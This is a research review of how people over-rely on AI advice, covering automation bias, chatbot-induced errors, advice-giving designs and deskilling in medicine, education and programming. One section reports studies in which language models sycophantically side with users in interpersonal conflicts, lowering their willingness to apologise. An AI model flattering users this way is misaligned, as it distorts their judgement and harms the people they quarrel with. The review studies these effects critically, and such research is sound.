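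Medicine has similar cases. Some machines that record the heart's electrical activity also print a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians caught most of the machines' wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but accepted about a quarter of them. Ten per cent of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

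| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists with some mammograms they would have rated wrongly on their own. The experiment also differs from a real clinic, where users might soon lose confidence in a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

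Doctors also over-rely on language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias in their diagnoses when they used a recent model that was sometimes wrong.

### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Shaw and Nave (2026) note in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that this preference often appears in structured tasks.

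The two findings are compatible, because people can prefer an algorithm until they see it fail. Giving up on it then is usually a mistake. If an algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent, the algorithm will probably make an error within the first few cases. Somebody who then switches to the person's judgement will get about ten fewer answers right in every hundred later cases.

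People's opinion of their own ability also affects how much they rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis list it among the causes of under-reliance, and a belief in the machine's superiority among the causes of over-reliance. That could explain why trained officers in Kenya and judges in American courts so often overruled their tools. It doesn't explain why the radiologists, who were also trained, followed wrong suggestions.

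Chatbots may attract more algorithm appreciation and less algorithm aversion than forecasting algorithms do, because their mistakes are harder to notice. When it rains on a day that was forecast to be dry, people can see that the forecast was wrong, but a chatbot's wrong answer reads as fluently as a right one. Users who can't check the answer may never discover the mistake that would have put them off.

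### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave tested how people use a chatbot when they could catch its mistakes with some effort. In three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Most people first think the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p, because if it cost 10p, the notebook alone would cost £1.10.

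In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation.

People who had access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it were more confident, averaging 77 per cent compared with 65 per cent for those working alone.

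Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own. Across three experiments, they classed as surrender 73 per cent of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. But the experiments recorded only people's answers, not their reasoning, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

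The rate at which people followed wrong answers also exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give, so many who followed them would have given them anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

Based on the same figures, even a poor adviser can help on average. People with a chatbot that was right half the time solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than people working alone. If they used a chatbot of different accuracy in the same way, they would do better than people working alone whenever it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. With one that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would solve 67 per cent.

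#### Rewards and feedback

In another experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. All of them could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
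| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who saw the chatbot fail rejected more of its wrong answers and slightly fewer of its right ones, so their reliance became more appropriate. Algorithm aversion would instead predict that they simply turn against it. It is impossible to tell whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, because the same people got both.

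Rewards and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong answers, though. People who got neither scored about 12 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. For people who got both, the gap was about 19 points, because their accuracy rose more when they worked alone than when the chatbot was wrong. Accuracy alone was measured with only one puzzle per person, so it is uncertain whether the gap really grew, but there is no sign that it shrank.

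A time limit made people worse at catching the chatbot's mistakes. When people had 30 seconds per puzzle and the chatbot they consulted gave a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent across all the experiments.

In this study, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence tended to resist them. If reasoning ability has fallen in some countries, people there may have become slightly worse at catching AI's mistakes.

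### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether people could admit that they had no answer, which the puzzles had not tested. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. Language models learn mostly from text, so the questions were about details that people seldom describe in writing. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly. Participants did not know that the questions had been designed this way. In four experiments they could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and in the last it appeared automatically.

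| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% |

Across the experiments that scored accuracy, people with no money at stake got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Besides filling gaps in their knowledge, the AI therefore led people to give up right answers that they knew or would have guessed.

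In the second experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28 per cent of the questions right, a close match. With AI, average confidence rose to 76 and accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

Some participants had a small incentive to be careful. They gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 for each wrong one and got nothing if they declined to answer, so guessing was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, the incentive raised the share of questions that people declined from 32 to 41 per cent without AI and from 2 to 8 per cent with it. People also asked for the AI's advice less often. Even so, those with AI got 16 per cent right and about 76 per cent wrong. They would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

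The experiments show how advice can go wrong, but they don't measure how AI usually affects people's accuracy. With an AI that is mostly right, people should say "I don't know" less often, because they would know more. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same film questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. Marcoccia and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right.

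Some participants' trust may also have been reasonable. Chatbots can answer many questions about films correctly, and a person who has never noticed the colour of a cartoon turtle has little reason to doubt an AI's answer. The loss of right answers is the clearest sign of over-reliance, since some people must have set aside what they knew.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

In these experiments, the AI led people away from their own answers. AI can also do harm by agreeing with people. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users "sycophancy".

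Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

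Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how chatbots that side with their users affect people's judgement. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was set up either to side with them or not to. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on being in the right, and about 10 per cent lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel.

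An earlier draft, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests one reason is that the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

The experiments compared two chatbots, so they don't show whether people would have judged their quarrels better without a chatbot. Nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels, and some of the people the chatbot supported may have deserved it. The imaginary quarrels avoid this problem, since each came from a post whose writer had been voted in the wrong, but participants had to judge somebody else's behaviour as if it were their own.

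Weight of advice is the distance a person moves toward the advice, divided by the gap between the advice and their first estimate. It cannot detect the influence of advice that agrees with that estimate. If someone first estimates 40 and the AI also says 40, the movement and the gap are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. The person keeps the same answer but becomes more confident in it.

An adviser's agreement should make a person more confident only if the adviser would have disagreed with a worse view. Suppose half of the people who ask about a quarrel are in the right. A frank friend supports 90 per cent of those who are right and 10 per cent of those who are wrong, so anybody the friend supports has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If a chatbot supports 90 per cent of those who are right but 51 per cent of those who are wrong, its support raises the chance that a person is right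 from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent.

People, however, rated the agreeable chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make them more sycophantic. In one experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to their judgements.

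### When it makes sense to follow

Following an adviser that is usually right is sensible. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes greater reliance on an AI as rational when the user judges it to be more accurate, and Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time gains 25 right answers in every 100 by copying an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time. They will also repeat the AI's five mistakes, but the gain outweighs these unless one of them is very serious.

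Checking takes time, and most checks of a good adviser's answers find no mistakes. If an AI is wrong once in 20 answers, and a five-minute check catches half of its mistakes, a person has to spend more than three hours on average to catch one. That much checking is well worth it for a cancer diagnosis but not for a question about a film.

Relying on AI advice does harm when people fail to notice the exceptions, where the advice is wrong. A specific fact that the machine lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example of the professor and the cinema, is a better guide to these cases than a vague feeling of doubt, which served judges poorly when they overruled their risk scores. Knowing what a machine is bad at can also help. People who knew that language models learn mostly from text might have been warier of the advice on the film questions, since few people write about the colour of a cartoon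 turtle. Mistakes are harder to notice in advice about quarrels, because people who have just been told they were right have little reason to look for one.

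## Ways of giving advice that keep people judging

How well people use a piece of advice depends on how they receive it. A designer can delay the AI's answer, add reasons or evidence, withhold the answer when the AI is unsure, or let people decide alone and use the AI only on appeal. All these designs are meant to keep people thinking, and most of them take extra time.

These designs can also make people too suspicious of the AI, which does the most harm when the AI is good. Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time. If a design makes people wrongly overrule one more in every 100 of its right answers, the design must also help them correct 19 more in every 100 of its wrong answers to keep overall accuracy the same.

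### Deciding before seeing the advice

Once an answer is on the screen, checking whether it sounds right is easier than working out the problem. "Cognitive forcing" designs make people do some of their own thinking first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. One design had people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, another showed the advice only if they clicked for it, and the third made them wait for it.

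With these designs, people followed fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would probably drop the most effective ones. The designs also gave the most help to people who enjoy hard thinking, who may need it least.

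Making people look at advice is easier than making them think about it. The clinical officers in Nairobi had to open every red warning but rarely followed one in full.

### Explanations and evidence

Explaining an AI's answer often makes it more persuasive without helping people notice when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions from a law-school entrance test. The advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Wrong answers come with reasons too, so an explanation doesn't help people tell whether an answer is right unless they check the reasons.

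Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this with mazes, where an AI suggested the exit and could highlight a route to it. The explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where following a highlighted route is much quicker than finding one. Similarly, few people can tell whether 8,633 is a prime number, but if an AI says it is not, because 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone with a calculator can check in seconds. An explanation that the number "has the typical features of a non-prime" would not help them check.

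Most questions outside mathematics have no such short proof, but an AI can show the documents behind its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false. According to the evidence, the claim distorted a quotation, which said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

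For each claim, people saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open two documents. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

| | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
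| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. People relied on the documents more than on anything else, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links. Putting the text on the same page probably led more people to open it, although people who agree to take part in an experiment may also be more diligent. Explanations partly replaced reading. Of the people without an explanation, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with just over half of those who had one.

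People made fairly little use of wrong verdicts, but it is unclear whether the evidence was the reason, because everybody could open it and there was no group to compare with. "Do more research" was also an easy choice, because nobody who chose it had to do any. Warren and colleagues had originally asked whether each claim was true, but changed the question after people in a trial run read the documents and ignored the AI. The trial run may be more encouraging than the main result for anyone who wants people to keep judging.

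Evidence can also mislead. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Advice that the AI sometimes withholds

An AI that withholds answers when it is likely to be wrong gives people fewer wrong answers to follow. But this helps only if people do better alone on those questions than they would with the AI's advice. Suppose an AI withholds 20 answers, of which 8 would have been right and 12 wrong. With the advice, people might answer correctly 90 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong, which would give them about 11 correct answers out of 20. If the questions are hard and people would get only 8 right alone, withholding the advice leaves them with about 3 fewer correct answers.

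Sometimes withholding advice may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. People answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI twice displayed "No advice available" instead of a recommendation. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's choice in the last two decisions, where everybody got advice.

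| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highest (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between them and the self-rated experts probably isn't. The experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When their first answer was bad, those whom the AI always advised accepted its recommendation 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. There was no such fall among experts whose AI sometimes abstained.

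Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since experts reported about 20 per cent less of it when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, out of a 15-point gap. The AI that always advised twice recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well. This could also explain the gap if it annoyed the experts, but the researchers looked for signs of annoyance and found none.

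The experiment did not test whether abstaining protects people from wrong advice, because the AI's recommendations were always good. It also abstained at random, although people had been told that it would give advice when its input was useful. A real system would have to detect when it was likely to be wrong, and the models that Artificial Analysis tested differ enormously in how often they guess. Answering first can also give little protection, since everyone else in the experiment had committed to an answer and still switched about 70 per cent of the time.

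### Treatments to give and treatments to avoid

A designer can also change what the AI recommends. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested telling doctors which treatments to avoid and found that it did not work. The idea was that doctors would keep thinking because they still had to choose among the rest.

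In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure, and too much of either can do harm. The AI found the 100 past cases most similar to the patient, compared death rates under twelve treatment plans, and favoured the plan with the lowest rate. In the records of 6,928 patients, its choices looked better overall than the original doctors' choices. But the advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal test results, the ones doctors most want help with.

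The researchers therefore chose six complicated cases and gave them to 228 American critical-care doctors. Five specialists had already rated every possible plan. Each doctor saw one kind of advice and decided one case without any.

| What the doctor saw | Chose a best-rated plan | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
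| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did clearly better than those who saw options to avoid. No kind of advice made a statistically clear difference compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came close.

Doctors could only partly tell good advice from poor. They chose the exact plan the AI recommended 27 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for doctors without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor plans. But when the plan was poor, they also tended to choose a similar plan that was better, for instance by accepting the AI's advice on fluids and changing the drugs. Doctors who saw options to avoid did worse at this, and often dropped a good treatment when the AI wrongly warned against it.

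Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation made doctors reconsider the case, while several options made them spend their effort on the advice. One doctor wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." The evidence for this explanation is thin, since only seven doctors said the advice had made them think harder. With just six cases, the results also depend heavily on where the best plans happened to lie. If they were close to the AI's poor recommendations, a doctor who moved only part of the way towards the AI would have reached them.

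Instead of recommending a treatment, an AI can give doctors other information, such as what is unusual about a patient or what other doctors have done. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) had 25 doctors think aloud while using such information. The doctors found it useful when it added to what they knew, but the study was about how they reasoned, not whether their decisions improved.

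### Appeals to the machine

Under Major League Baseball's 2026 rules, the umpire calls every pitch without seeing the result from the automated twelve-camera system, so there is no advice to over-rely on. The batter, pitcher or catcher can then challenge the call by tapping his cap or helmet, and the system settles it.

Under Major League Baseball's rules (MLB, 2025), each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. Players must challenge immediately and without help from the bench. A team with none left gets one in each extra inning. MLB reported that challenges took 13.8 seconds on average in a trial before the 2025 season.

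By mid-June 2026, players had made 4,452 challenges and the machine had overturned 53.3 per cent of the calls, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. Blum reports that it overturned 5,686 of 10,557 challenged calls, or 54 per cent, over the full season. Catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent.

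Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, much as doctors may ask for autopsies mainly in puzzling cases, so umpires' error rate is higher on challenged calls than on all calls. In 2025 umpires missed about 10.9 calls a game, by FanGraphs' count, out of roughly 152. In 2026 players challenged 4.35 calls a game and won about 2.3. If umpires were as accurate as the year before, the challenges corrected about a fifth of their mistakes and raised the share of right calls from 92.8 to about 94.4 per cent.

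The overturn rate also depends on what is at stake. Up to mid-June, players won 59 per cent of their challenges on the first pitch to a batter but only 38 per cent with three balls and two strikes, when the call can end the batter's turn. They were apparently willing to gamble on a doubtful challenge when winning it mattered more. So the rate could rise or fall without any change in the umpires. (Comparing umpires' accuracy with earlier years has become harder too. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* estimates that its new definition of a strike, which follows the machine's zone, counts about 1.5 more calls in every 100 as wrong.)

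Challenges leave most mistakes uncorrected, about 8.6 a game on the same assumption, even though the machine could call every pitch. MLB says players strongly preferred challenges to full automation. The system also moves some of the judging from the umpire to the players, whose skill at it varies. J.T. Realmuto, the most successful of the busier catchers, won 81 per cent of his challenges.

Appeals work in baseball because the player sees the pitch up close and has a strong reason to object to a bad call. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may not know there is anything to appeal.

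### Checks that loosen with experience

Utah is testing a system in which an AI makes the decisions and doctors check them. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Doctors approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it, review the next 400 afterwards, and then check a weekly sample.

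The early stages can catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake in one prescription in 200, the chance of seeing none would be 61 per cent in the first 100 prescriptions and 8 per cent in the first 500. Those figures assume that the doctor notices every mistake, which becomes less likely after dozens of faultless prescriptions. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the damage, but loosening the checks on the same schedule would be much riskier for drugs that can kill.

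### How the designs compare

| Design | Accuracy | Time | Acceptance | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding or waiting first | People follow fewer wrong suggestions | An extra step or a delay | Users like the most effective versions least | Experiment |
| Explanations | Help when they make checking easier | Reading time | Often raise agreement with right and wrong advice alike | Experiments |
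| Evidence on the page | Unknown, with no comparison group | Up to two documents per claim | Most people read it | Experiment |
| Abstaining | Unknown for an AI that abstains when unsure | Less advice to weigh | Higher among self-rated experts | Experiment |
| One recommended treatment | Better than options to avoid, not clearly better than no advice | Under two minutes a case, typically, across all formats | Doctors often adapt the advice | Experiment with written cases |
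| Challenges | About 2.3 wrong calls corrected a game | About a minute a game | Players prefer them to full automation | Real games |
| Checks that loosen | Too early to tell | Less of doctors' time at each stage | Too early to tell | Real patients |

In these examples, only the last two designs in the table have been used for real decisions, and only baseball's has a full season of results. It relies on a machine more accurate than the umpire and on players who object when he is wrong. Somebody asking a chatbot about a pension has no opponent to object to a bad answer. For that person, evidence that is quick to check looks like the best option, since people do seem to read it, but researchers still need to compare people who get it with people who don't.

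## Skills lost and skills gained by working with AI

People who use AI advice every day may judge well with its help while becoming bad at judging on their own. To find out whether AI has changed people's own ability, researchers have to test them without it and compare their results with those of similar people who never had it.

Simpler comparisons can mislead. Scores usually drop when the AI tool is taken away, because it was supplying some of the right answers. Comparing people with their own earlier results is better, but ignores what they would have learned in the meantime without the tool. In this invented example, everyone takes a test without AI in January and again in June.

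| Group | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who worked without AI | 60 | 80 |
| Trainees who worked with AI | 60 | 65 |
| Experienced staff who worked without AI | 85 | 85 |
| Experienced staff who worked with AI | 85 | 78 |

The experienced staff who used AI got worse at working alone, which researchers call deskilling. A before-and-after comparison would make the AI look helpful to the trainees, because those who used it improved, but they improved by 15 points less than they would have without it. Yuhe Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, call this "never-skilling". An experienced person may recover a lost skill with practice, but a trainee who never had it has to learn it from the beginning.

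### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

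Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they had already acquired the skill. They found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, which suggests that the growths they missed were mostly less dangerous ones. However, advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a small change.

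The study had no comparison group of clinics that never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired, he says. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

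The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, according to Healthcare in Europe, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own a few months earlier. If they had lost only the ability to work without the AI, their results with it should have been at least as good as before. Either the AI made them less careful even when it was on, or something else, such as workload, lowered the rate both with and without it.

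In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who use AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other tasks, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. The study did not measure this shift. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

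| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear before-and-after change in either group. But the trial could have missed a modest loss. Among experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also learning the job over those months, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

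Both studies could still be right. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit of waiting for the AI to point things out might fade once doctors stop using it. In that case, the AI would have made the Polish doctors search less carefully without reducing their skill.

### Practising with a chatbot

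The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to practise with or without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help.

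Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor version of it. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and told it to give hints but not the answer. The scores below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and are adjusted for pupils' previous grades.

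| Practised with | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 64% | 32% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot therefore did much better while practising but scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than those without AI. They still thought they had learned as much as anyone else. Pupils with the tutor believed it had improved their exam results, though it made no detectable difference.

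Copying is a better explanation for the harm than the chatbot's mistakes, even though the chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time. Each exam question resembled a practice problem, so Bastani and colleagues could check whether those mistakes carried over to the exam. Where the chatbot's reasoning had often been wrong in practice, its users did not fall clearly further behind on the matching exam question. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to ask.

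#### Programmers and a new tool

Adults who learn at work can make the same mistake. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The programmers with AI scored about four points lower out of 27, a gap of 15 percentage points, though the paper gives 17 per cent. They were furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because those without it had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. On average the AI did not make people significantly faster, because some spent a long time writing questions to it. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, also sees errors as the main worry, since people who oversee AI-written code need to know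 when it is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped people by how they had used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or repair their code, and their three groups each averaged less than 40 per cent on the quiz. Another twelve asked about concepts or asked it to explain its code, and their groups each averaged 65 per cent or more, about the same as people without AI. The groups were small, with as few as two members. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers to start with.

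#### Giving up sooner

The same thing can happen within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Some participants worked through problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, and GPT-5 already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, which participants could skip.

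| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| 2. Fractions | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3. Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could reach three by copying from the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to leave out using a short test that everybody took alone at the start. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

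These results are very unlikely to reflect a loss of skill, because people do not forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just had more practice, and those with AI may have resented losing access to it. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in reading. Of the problems they attempted, people who had used AI solved about 83 per cent and the others about 90 per cent. Participants earned the same whether or not they solved anything, so the experiments do not show whether people would give up as readily on a decision that mattered to them.

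As in the study of programmers, the harm was concentrated among people who took answers from the AI. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of AI users said they had mainly done this, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done equally well on the opening test, but it had three easy problems and may have missed differences in motivation.

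Cheating is another weakness of online experiments like these. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to recording screens.

### Homework since ChatGPT

A few sessions in an experiment may differ from years of ordinary schoolwork. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study by Sina Rismanchian and colleagues of ALEKS, a mathematics website with more than four million users a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to give to one.

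From early 2023, students spent less and less time on word problems, while the time they spent on graphing problems stayed about the same. By the end of 2025, high-school students were spending 31 per cent less time on each word problem. College students got more word problems right when they practised unsupervised, but did worse on the same kinds of problem in supervised placement tests, where their success rate fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent. (FutureEd also describes this as a 25 per cent reduction in the odds, which would mean a fall from 80 to only 75 per cent.) Results on graphing problems did not fall.

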